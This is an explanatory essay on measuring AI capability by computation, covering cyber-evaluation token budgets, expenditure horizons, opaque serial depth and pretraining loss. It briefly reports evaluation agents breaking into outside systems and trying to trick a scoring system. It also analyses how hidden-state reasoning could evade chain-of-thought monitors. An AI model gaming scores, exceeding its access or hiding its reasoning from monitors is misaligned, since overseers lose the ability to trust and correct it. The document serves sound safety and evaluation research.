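Grading by complexity might be more useful if the questions were closer to real attacks. Hernández-Orallo suggests extending the method to games and other interactive tasks. An evaluator could similarly plant a flaw in a program, write an exploit for it, and calculate how many bits of hints a reference model needs to carry out the attack. This would give each flaw a difficulty rating before any frontier model had attempted it. But the reference model would have to be capable enough to complete the attack with hints, and planted flaws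 might differ in difficulty from accidental ones.

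## Capability as performance at a given amount of computation

C-test ONE rates a question by how many bits of hints and how many tokens one reference model needs to answer it. Evaluators can also compare systems by measuring the same two quantities on a fixed question. Sunehag develops the theory of such comparisons, in which depth is a property of the system that has to produce an output rather than of the output itself.

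### Least work, depth and grasp

A system starts in some state r, which includes everything stored in it, such as a language model's weights or a chess engine's opening book. It receives a task and perhaps an extra input p, such as a hint. An evaluator grades the output, and q is the grade required. The *least work* is

w_r(q, λ) = min { work r does on input p : |p| ≤ λ and the output reaches q }

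Here λ is the maximum length of the extra input. If no input within that limit leads to a good enough output, the least work is infinite. Raising the limit allows more inputs, so it can only lower the least work or leave it unchanged.

With no limit, the input could simply contain the answer. Sunehag therefore defines *depth* with a limit close to the length of the shortest description of an acceptable answer:

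d_r(q, s) = w_r(q, C(q) + s)

C(q) is the length of the shortest program that, given the task, outputs an acceptable answer on a fixed reference computer. The margin s plays the same role as Bennett's significance parameter.

*Grasp* is the set of grades a system can reach with a work budget w and an input limit λ:

G_r(λ, w) = { q : w_r(q, λ) ≤ w }

As w varies, these sets form the system's grasp profile. One system dominates another if it can reach every grade the other can reach, using no more work than the other needs.

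Sunehag measures description length on the reference computer but counts work in the system being tested. If each system's own shortest successful input set its limit instead, a weak model that can produce an exploit only when someone pastes it into the prompt would get a limit long enough for the whole exploit. It would look as good as a model that writes the exploit itself. Counting work on the reference computer would be no better, because every system would get the same figure, Bennett's depth of the output.

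Evaluators can measure grasp without computing C(q), which nobody can do in general, because they choose λ directly. If every system gets the same prompt and nothing else, the least work is the work of that run. Plots of benchmark scores against tokens or money therefore approximate a grasp profile, but only roughly, because a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

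### What a hint is worth

Sunehag illustrates the trade-off between information and work with a search for a secret string of n bits. A checking program accepts only the right string. The system gets the string's first λ bits as a hint and tries every n-bit string that begins with them, in order. Each try counts as one unit of work. If the right string comes last, the least work with a hint of λ bits is 2^(n−λ).

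For a 20-bit string, this is 1,048,576 tries with no hint, 524,288 with a one-bit hint and 1,024 with a ten-bit hint. Each extra bit halves the number of tries, so a system limited to 1,000 tries needs a hint of at least 11 bits. These figures apply only to this search procedure, and a system that could work backwards from the checking program's code might need far fewer tries.

Hints can make a similar difference in a cyber test. Suppose a program has 1,024 functions, one of them flawed, and a model would otherwise examine them one at a time. A hint that names the flawed function conveys 10 bits of information and could cut the search about a thousandfold. A model that exploits the flaw after such a hint may be far from able to find it unaided, so a test result means little without a record of the help given.

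### Repeated attempts

A language model's output is partly random, so it can succeed on a prompt once and fail on the same prompt the next time. Sunehag defines a *reliable work budget* as the smallest budget that gives a required chance of success. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability θ, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − θ)^k. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts needs 22 attempts to reach 90% reliability, and a model that succeeds on 40% needs 5.

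In Sunehag's example, the least work needed to produce the answer is the same for both models, because either can produce it in one run if the input dictates the right tokens. The models differ only in how often they generate those tokens on their own. Training can therefore make a model much more reliable without changing what it can output.

These models score 10% and 40% on a benchmark that allows one attempt, but someone who can retry freely and recognise success can get the same reliability from the weaker model with 4.4 times the computation. Attackers are often in this position when they test exploits on their own copy of a program. Retrying against a company's live network is riskier because failed attempts can alert the defenders. Retries also help less if the attempts aren't independent, for example because the model makes the same mistake every time.

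### Rankings that change with the budget

An ordinary benchmark score is one point on a system's profile, the curve of its score against spending. METR (2026) calls it score at fixed expenditure in a taxonomy of capability metrics. Alternatives include the spending needed to reach a fixed score, and the score at which further spending stops helping much. A single score is enough if the curve is nearly flat, but not if the system keeps improving as spending increases.

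If one system needs less computation to reach a low grade and another needs less to reach a high grade, a benchmark can rank either one first, depending on how much computation it allows. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) found several such cases in *When Agents Slow Down*, which tested four AI agents on fourteen open-ended problems, such as writing faster code, with a target of 100 million tokens per session.

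The results are reported as Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of having the better solution. If one side makes ten independent attempts and the other makes one, each of the eleven solutions is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are ten to one. A tenfold increase in independent attempts is worth 400 points. Several agents gained faster than this baseline at small budgets, when they could build on their own earlier work. In the pooled results, all four agents were gaining more slowly by the largest budgets.

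The best way to use tokens changed with the budget. On a puzzle about packing shapes, one long session of the Kimi K2.7 model did best at small budgets. With 100 million tokens, three shorter sessions beat one long session by 264 points, meaning they produced the better solution about 82% of the time. Three sessions also beat ten by 355 points. A benchmark that allowed only one session would therefore have understated what the model could do at that budget.

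People also overtook agents in one programming contest. Two agents improved quickly and then levelled off within runs rated at up to 72 hours, while the top ten human contestants kept improving for days and passed them. If Liu and colleagues chose those contestants by their final results, as seems likely, the comparison favours people who improved late. But it still shows that an agent's lead after an hour doesn't guarantee a lead after a week.

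### What a pass or a fail proves

A larger budget makes a score more informative only if the test measures the right thing. Sunehag calls a test *sound* if every output that passes meets the real goal, and *complete* if every output that meets the goal passes. Unit tests, which run a program on selected inputs and check the results, are complete if the expected results are right, because a correct program will pass them all. They aren't sound, because a program can pass by storing the expected results, even if it gets every other input wrong.

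A pass on a sound test proves that the system met the goal, but a fail on a complete test proves only that this particular output did not. To show that a system can't meet the goal within a budget, an evaluator would have to establish that it fails a complete test on every allowed input. Many benchmarks are neither sound nor complete. SWE-bench Verified, for example, produced both false passes and false fails.

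False passes and false fails can partly cancel out. The pass rate exceeds the true success rate by the share of all runs that are false passes minus the share that are false fails. If a model passes 30% of runs, and 10% of all runs are false passes and 5% are false fails, its true success rate is 25%.

Safety evaluators need both sound and complete tests. If a model can read a secret file only by breaking into a network, then reading the file is a sound test of whether it can break in. To rule out an ability, evaluators need a complete test, which can be much easier than the full attack. For example, if every route to the target begins with a foothold on one machine, gaining that foothold is a complete test. A model that can't gain it within the computation budget with any prompt can't complete the attack within that budget either.

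More computation can make an unsound test less reliable, because the system has more time to find a loophole. Sunehag discusses evaluations in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in July 2026. According to the investigators, most of the agents that tried to trick the scoring system had received an impossible task by mistake. Any pass that additional computation produces on such a task is false.

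### Token budgets in cyber evaluations

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *More compute, more capability* that raising the usual limit on cyber tasks from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million increases the best models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, at 80% reliability. These models would therefore fall below an 8-hour threshold at the usual limit but exceed it at the higher one.

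The apparent speed of progress also depends on the token budget. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. In its later analysis, the trend for models released in the previous year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. At that rate, a time horizon that doubles every four months with the smaller budget would double every two and a half months with the larger one.

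Small budgets have this effect because they cut off the longest tasks first. AISI found that when a task takes a person ten times as long, a model needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, so higher spending doesn't necessarily mean that models have become less economical. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes between models using more computation because they take on larger tasks and models using more computation relative to the cost of a person doing the same task.

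In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run with the larger budget cost around $10, and none cost more than $60. An individual criminal could afford that, so it is hard to justify testing for dangerous capabilities with a much smaller budget by arguing that real attackers would spend less.

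Longer attacks show the same pattern. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* used a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. With the budget held at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released 18 months later. Newer models have since finished the whole attack, but none with a budget below 30 million tokens.

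Extra computation helps more on some kinds of task than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that all ten models tested on AISI's shorter cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, raising the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million added only about 0.3 points. AISI suggests that computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. If so, tests with low token budgets are especially likely to understate hacking ability.

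The evaluators also told models whether they had completed each cyber task, which is extra information in Sunehag's terms. Such feedback can raise scores a lot. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, letting models submit further answers raised scores by 25.2 percentage points when they were told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they weren't. The feedback is less artificial in hacking than in an exam, because an attacker can usually see whether an exploit has worked.

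Larger budgets may help attack more than defence. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench, which tests offensive skills, rises with spending, while extra spending brought no meaningful improvement on the defensive test BOTS v1. If this held generally, cheaper computation would favour attackers. But the two benchmarks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

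### The expenditure horizon

Token budgets don't show how an agent compares with a person who has the same resources. In July 2026, METR proposed measuring this with the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person improve a solution by the same amount. The agent achieves more than the person below that budget and less above it. Developers' system cards often compare models with people at a single point instead. For example, the Claude Opus 5 system card includes AI research tasks where the model has to beat the score a person achieved after a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours.

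METR tried the new measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two prolific contributors' answers implied that a 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that work costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. At that rate, $10,000 spent on human labor would buy a speed-up of about 4%.

METR then ran six agents, starting from a record set in March 2026. After spending more than $10,000, it estimated expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000. Repeated measurements showed that the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came only from random variation in training times. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but these were small compared with what people had already achieved.

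These estimates are rough. The estimated cost of human work is based mainly on two interviews and a language model's judgments. Experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, and METR thinks a better setup would cut costs substantially but wouldn't change the horizons dramatically. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so current horizons are probably longer.

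The expenditure horizon could be useful for a threshold on automated AI research, but it is undefined once agents outperform people at every budget. A rule based on it would have to treat that case as exceeding the limit, not as missing data.

### The Navier–Stokes run

In September 2026, OpenAI solved a mathematical problem that had been open for about 90 years, using far more computation than any of these evaluations allowed. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how an internal model proved that the equations for fluid flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Around 10,000 agents worked at once and found the proof in 88 hours, using about 130 billion output tokens. Axios reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars.

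Sunehag uses the word *grind* for success that takes a lot of work, and the run looks like an example. Its token count is at least 2,600 times AISI's budget of 50 million, which also includes input tokens. Nobody else had solved the problem with any amount of work, so the model may have understood it better than any earlier system did. The high token count therefore doesn't show that the model was weak.

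GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean accepts only valid proofs, so the check is a sound test if the formal statement matches the original problem. The check isn't a complete test of proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, because even a correct proof can't pass until it is translated.

The model would almost certainly have scored zero on this problem in an evaluation capped at 50 million tokens. Such an evaluation could also miss a software flaw that takes thousands of times the usual budget to find. Even if only governments and large companies can afford to find such flaws, others can reuse a result with little computation once it exists. According to Sunehag, a paper posted the day after OpenAI's announcement used a language model to inspect the Lean proof and prove a further result. An exploit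 can spread just as quickly, so a threshold shouldn't be based only on what a typical attacker could afford to discover.

### Upper bounds and system boundaries

The 130 billion tokens are only an upper bound on the minimum work needed. OpenAI set some groups of agents to prove that singularities can form and others to prove that they can't, so at least some of the effort was wasted. A better-directed run might have needed far fewer tokens.

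A lower bound would require showing that every successful run, on every allowed input, takes at least a certain amount of work. This is easy to show for the search for a secret string because the procedure is fixed and simple. For a language model, there are more than 2^1,000 possible inputs of up to 1,000 bits, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. AISI's figure of 30 million tokens for its company network is therefore the smallest budget at which AISI has seen a model succeed, and a better prompt could lower it.

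A curve that levels off is some evidence that more computation wouldn't help. AISI is developing a way to choose budgets by checking whether more computation still lets a model solve harder tasks. But a plateau can have several causes. On AISI's company network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably levelled off because it lacked the necessary skills, while Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. McFadyen and colleagues warn that limits on time or the number of turns can also cause one.

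Sunehag proves that evaluators can build tests with a guaranteed lower bound. For a suitable system, they list every answer it can give within a certain budget and input limit, and accept only an answer that isn't on the list. Repeating this with larger budgets produces a test with increasingly hard levels. But the accepted answers are arbitrary strings, so the ability to produce them has no clear connection with hacking or any other dangerous skill.

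The amount of work counted also depends on where evaluators draw the system's boundary. Before the Navier–Stokes proof, nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents had spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI gave that result to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, along with useful ideas from other groups. If evaluators count only the group that found the proof, this help is treated as input and the work that produced it is left out. The total for everything the agents attempted is about 300 billion output tokens. Neither total includes the computation used for training, although OpenAI switched to a further-trained version of the model during the effort.

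For a capability threshold, the system being measured should include whatever an attacker could combine with the model, such as public exploits, tools and software that retries failed attempts. A developer that keeps the weights private can restrict some of these combinations. Once the weights are public, anyone can replace the surrounding software and use more computation.

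## Serial depth of neural networks

Token counts measure how much work a system does, but not how much of that work has to happen in order. *Serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but four people can do them in three rounds (four additions, then two, then one), so the serial depth is three. But if each of eight clues gives the location of the next, finding the last one takes eight steps however many people search.

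Almost all large language models are *transformers*, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. To choose the next token, a transformer passes information up the stack, never back down, and each layer works on the results of the layer below. A model with 80 layers therefore performs 80 layers of computation in sequence for each token, whether the question is easy or hard.

A model can do more computation in sequence by writing intermediate text, called its *chain of thought*. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so an 80-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can run up to 80,000 layers in sequence. This matters for safety because people and monitoring software can read the text. If planning an attack takes more sequential steps than one pass allows, the model has to write down some of its reasoning.

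### Counting the steps nobody can read

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this argument into a measure. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of a model's longest chain of dependent computation that does not pass through a human-readable step.

Simply counting layers would be too crude, because there is no agreed definition of a layer and some kinds involve more steps than others. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, instead treat a network as a circuit. Each gate in the circuit performs one simple operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The depth of a network that computes the function f is

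Depth(f) = min { longest path through C : C computes f and C is not too large }

Without the size limit, a circuit could store the answer to every possible input in a huge table, so even very long computations could look shallow. To get the opaque depth of a whole run, the researchers join all the model's passes into one circuit and find the greatest depth between points that people can read, such as written tokens.

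The paper's simplest example is a network that takes one number, passes it through two layers of four units, and outputs one number. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes 2 steps. Each unit in the second layer does four multiplications at once (1 step), adds the results in pairs (2 steps), and replaces a negative total with zero (1 step). The output takes 1 step of multiplication and 2 of addition, so the depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

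Like Bennett's logical depth, serial depth is a minimum that nobody can find exactly for a large object. But the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound. An upper bound is more useful here than a lower bound because it limits how much a model can work out in sequence without writing out intermediate steps.

For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum context lengths, the upper bounds on serial depth are 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its upper bound is only 2.6 times as high. Calculating these bounds by hand took hours. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates bounds from a model's code in seconds, but they are about 28% higher.

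Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the program on a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The model had 91 billion parameters, with 11 billion active at a time, and its bound was 4,096. The bound for Gemma 3 12B was 11,268, so they concluded that mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth than ordinary ones. The mixture-of-experts model had a context of only 512 tokens, but this explains little of the gap. By their hand formula, shortening Gemma 3 12B's context from 131,072 tokens to 512 would remove only 128 steps.

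The finding may not hold for other designs. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) applied the same program to the newer Gemma 4 family and got the opposite order. The upper bound was 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for an ordinary model with 31 billion. Since these are only upper bounds, the order of the actual depths could be different.

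### The November 2026 version

The result depends heavily on which steps count as readable. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for a step to count. The model must have learned in pretraining to produce human-understandable material, such as prose, code or images, at that step. Its vocabulary must not have expanded beyond what it learned in pretraining. And developers must not have modified the model to treat its tokens as a different kind of data, such as an encoding of its internal states.

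Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't violate these conditions, even if it makes the text hard to follow. Developers can therefore calculate the depth before training begins, from the architecture, the training plan and how they intend to run the model. The drawback is that a chain of thought could turn into gibberish without raising the measured depth.

For a standard transformer with L layers, width d (the number of values that represent each token) and a context of S tokens, the depth is roughly

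depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The brackets mean the logarithms are rounded up. Logarithms appear because most of a layer's steps add up long lists of numbers, and adding 8,192 numbers in pairs takes only 13 rounds.

For a model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the base-2 logarithms of the width and context are 13 and 17. Each layer therefore contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, which gives the model a depth of about 6,880. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters but adds only 4 steps per layer, which raises the depth by less than 5%, to 7,200. Doubling the context adds 80 steps in total, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth.

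The approximation gives 1,976 for Gemma 3 1B, close to the 1,954 that Sheffield and colleagues get from a detailed count. Their figure is less than half of DeepMind's 4,490 because each of their gates can perform any operation on two 32-bit values and can therefore replace several of DeepMind's. Depths from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

### Flat depth and rising capability

Depth has barely grown in open models in recent years. Sheffield and colleagues find that no open model that reasons in writing has a depth above 17,000 by their method, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so doubling depth takes 16 times as many active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers keep the usual balance between parameters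 and data, depth will double only every three to four years.

Layer counts have also stagnated. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, report that frontier models have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier. They also report that over the same period, developers increased the amount of reasoning models do when answering by a factor of 10,000. Vegesna and Dahal argue for deeper networks, so they have reason to stress the lack of growth, but the depth calculations for open models support them.

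There is less evidence about closed models. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which came out in March 2023. The models between GPT-4 and Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors.

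Capability has grown a great deal in the meantime. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Newer models with larger budgets have finished AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which GPT-4o barely began. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. A limit of twice GPT-4's depth would have allowed all of OpenAI's current frontier models.

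Depth therefore limits how much serial computation a network can do, but it does not measure the network's ability. Two networks with the same architecture have the same calculated depth, even if one is a frontier model and the other has random weights and outputs gibberish. A model can also recall an exploit, or check for many possible flaws in parallel, without a long chain of hidden steps.

Written reasoning avoids the ceiling entirely, and Sheffield and colleagues treat text passed between agents the same way. If the 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run exchanged only readable text, the whole run had the same opaque depth as a single pass of the model at full context.

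OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) and draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) both report that, as pretraining has progressed, models have improved even at solving problems without written reasoning. Depth should limit this ability most directly, so its growth suggests that earlier models were well below the limit set by their depth.

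One reason may be that models don't use all their layers fully. Vegesna and Dahal note that many layers in a typical transformer contribute very little to the output. To estimate how many layers influence the output, they convert the model's internal state after each layer into a prediction of the next token, then look for the layer at which that prediction comes close to the final one. They describe this as an imperfect proxy. Unlike opaque serial depth, it requires a trained model.

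Depth can still make training more efficient. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a 7.4-billion-parameter model that gains depth during training and matches a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks, using about a twentieth of the compute. Some of that gain may come from other improvements since 2020. Vegesna and Dahal estimate that a standard transformer trained on the same text needs 1.6 times as much compute as deeper designs at 10^20 FLOP, and project that it would need 3.1 times as much at 10^26 FLOP. A deeper model may therefore be more capable for a given training budget, but differences in budget, data and later training can easily outweigh this advantage.

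### Architectures that reason in hidden states

Opaque serial depth is much more useful for spotting a change in how models reason. It would jump if developers let models carry long chains of reasoning in internal states instead of text. A model also can't lower the figure by deliberately doing badly, because the calculation doesn't involve testing the model.

Meta's experimental COCONUT method, for example, feeds the model's final internal state, a long list of numbers, back into its first layer without converting it into a token. If the 80-layer model above did this for 1,000 steps, its depth would rise from 6,880 to 6.88 million, about 400 times the highest figure for any open model that reasons in writing. If a model could also store such states in a permanent memory and build on them later, its architecture itself would not limit the depth.

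A *looped transformer*, a less extreme case, passes information through some of its layers several times before producing a token. Running the whole 80-layer stack four times would raise the depth to about 27,500. But looping doesn't necessarily increase depth, since a developer could replace 120 different layers with two passes through 60.

OpenAI has reportedly used looping in part of Astra. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) describes concerns that other companies will copy the technique and take it further. OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. It's unclear whether looping is why Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessors'. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that extra loops made reasoning harder to monitor on some tasks,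 although looped models were not substantially worse than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

Complexity theory gives one reason to worry about greater depth. If widely believed conjectures are true, some problems that ordinary computers can solve efficiently cannot be solved by any low-depth circuit of reasonable size. One of them is a general form of planning in which each action has uncertain effects. Sheffield and colleagues hope that many dangerous projects, such as secretly running a copy of a model inside a company, also need long chains of reasoning. If they do, a shallow model would have to write some of its plan where a monitor could see it.

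However, the theorems describe how the required depth grows with problem size and don't establish whether a particular plan needs more than 6,880 steps. Sheffield and colleagues also acknowledge that models can do some harmful things without much hidden reasoning, so low depth doesn't rule out danger.

### Misleading depths and DiffusionGemma

The measure can also give a high figure for harmless computation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, performs two repetitive normalisation procedures in each of its 61 layers. Each procedure adds 100 steps, and the total of 12,200 is the largest part of the model's calculated depth. But each procedure only rescales 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't carry out any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition and suggest that developers could explain such exceptions case by case.

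Kimi-K3, another open Chinese model, is harder to judge. It uses a form of attention that passes information from token to token through an internal state, which makes it deeper than a standard transformer of its size. Sheffield and colleagues consider this somewhat concerning, but less so than the same depth reached by stacking more layers.

Measuring depth could also miss an increase in danger. If a developer already runs very deep models that communicate in text, letting them exchange internal states instead might hardly change the depth. But a large group of agents could then work together without anyone being able to read their messages. For this case, Sheffield and colleagues propose also measuring the most computation that any group of models performs without passing through readable text.

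The upper bound on the serial depth of Google's DiffusionGemma depends heavily on what counts as readable. Most language models write one token at a time, but DiffusionGemma starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises them all together, in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds it passes on the current tokens and a list of numbers for each position. If those lists are opaque, the bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. It falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure, if people can read them. The higher figure assumes all 48 rounds, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

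Engels and colleagues tested whether the lists were readable by keeping only a few likely tokens for each position. Keeping only the eight most likely, or only those with a probability above 3%, didn't reduce the model's performance on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks. With the 3% cut-off, most of the tokens kept were guesses at the final text or words close to it. Monitors also did about as well at extracting information from DiffusionGemma's reasoning as from Gemma 4's. These results support the lower figure.

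Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless classify DiffusionGemma as having high depth, because its hidden lists don't meet their conditions for readable text. They doubt that techniques for decoding internal states will fully replace written reasoning, and expect these techniques to work less well on larger models. Engels and colleagues warn that heavy reinforcement learning could make the states of future models much more opaque. If that happened to DiffusionGemma, its depth measured by DeepMind's method could rise from 1.1 to 28.6 times Gemma 4's without any change to its architecture.

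## Pretraining loss compared with capability scores

Serial depth depends on a network's design and doesn't change with training, whereas pretraining loss measures what the network has learned. Pretraining loss is also the only complexity-related measure that AI laboratories routinely calculate, because pretraining works by reducing it.

### Prediction as compression

Any model that predicts text can also compress it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation of loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Suppose a weaker and a stronger model give these invented probabilities:

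| Word | Weaker model | Bits | Stronger model | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1/16 | 4 | 1/16 | 4 |
| really | 1/64 | 6 | 1/32 | 5 |
| like | 1/8 | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| chocolate | 1/512 | 9 | 1/64 | 6 |
| Whole sentence | 2^(−22) | 22 | 2^(−16) | 16 |

Arithmetic coding uses the probabilities to compress the sentence. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first words in proportion to their probabilities, and keeps the part for "I". It then divides that part among the possible second words, and so on. After four words, the stronger model's interval is 2^(−16) wide, so a binary number of about 16 digits can identify it. Someone with that number and a copy of the model can recover the sentence by repeating the divisions.

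The loss is the average over the words, which is 5.5 bits for the weaker model and 4 for the stronger one. Developers usually use natural logarithms, which give 3.81 and 2.77. Perplexity is about 45 for the weaker model and 16 for the stronger one. A perplexity of 16 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 16 equally likely words.

The compressed file doesn't include the model, which can be far larger than the text. Kolmogorov complexity and epiplexity do count the length of the program that reproduces or predicts the data.

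Predicting text can take skill. For example, a model may have to follow a proof's argument to predict its last line. But pretraining loss is an average over all tokens, so it may barely change when a model gains an important skill. Suppose a million tokens of code include 100 that a model can predict well only if it recognises a certain kind of software flaw. If the model learns to do so, and its probability for those tokens rises from 1/1,024 to 1/2, its loss on each of them falls by 9 bits. Its average loss over the million tokens falls by only about 0.0006 in natural-logarithm units, which would hardly show in figures given to three decimal places.

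Early evidence linking compression to general ability came from *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), in which Huang and colleagues found that public models' average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as the models compressed text better. That was before developers used large amounts of reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Ivanov's more recent formula requires a model's release date as well as its perplexity to predict its index score, which suggests that newer models are more capable than older ones that compress text equally well.

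Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *PALOMA*, caution against assuming that a model's perplexity on one kind of text predicts its perplexity on others. OpenAI and Anthropic both measure loss on their own code, so a model could improve at biology without much change in either company's loss figures.

### OpenAI's loss series

The losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 start with GPT-3.5. Pachocki argues that most modern AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a compressor on a very large amount of data. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 summarises the rest of the case for using loss in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Loss expresses broad ability in one number and saturates less easily than benchmarks do. It may also be a warning sign of abilities that nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement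 learning, which may carry its own risks.

Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining losses although they came out almost three years apart. Over the same period, the company's scores on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 153. The loss then dropped from around 0.90 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732.

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Getting from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-4.5's would take about 15 months at the earlier rate and about two months at the later one. They note that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR estimates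 that the decline became between four and ten times faster, depending on how one fits the trend.

Some of the flat stretch may come from how OpenAI measured loss. The company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that compressed the code equally well would have a loss of about 0.95 per token instead of 0.90, which is a larger difference than the one between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. This could have hidden progress in 2023 and 2024, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

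The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact. The blog *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts this but notes that OpenAI itself says the set of held-out code is small.

### Possible causes of the break

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI worked through a backlog. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, while outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four. OpenAI would therefore have had time to fix its problems, apply the accumulated research and scale up with computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but regards it as the default explanation that others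 have to beat.

More worryingly, AI systems may have begun to speed up pretraining research. Pachocki wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. This forecast doesn't show that AI caused the break in early 2026.

If a backlog caused the break, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. This hasn't clearly happened yet. The unreleased November model has a loss 0.029 below Astra's, which is about two months of progress at the new rate. It would be roughly on trend if OpenAI released it in January.

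Anthropic's pretraining losses provide a partial check. According to 机器之心, they fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. An unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.225, so the rate of decline since April is about 0.043 a year. But this comparison exaggerates the speed-up, because it compares released models with one that customers may not get for months.

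Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. A backlog would produce a sharper break at the company whose pretraining had stalled, so it probably explains much of OpenAI's break, although it doesn't explain why Anthropic would have sped up at all.

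### Models with similar losses and different scores

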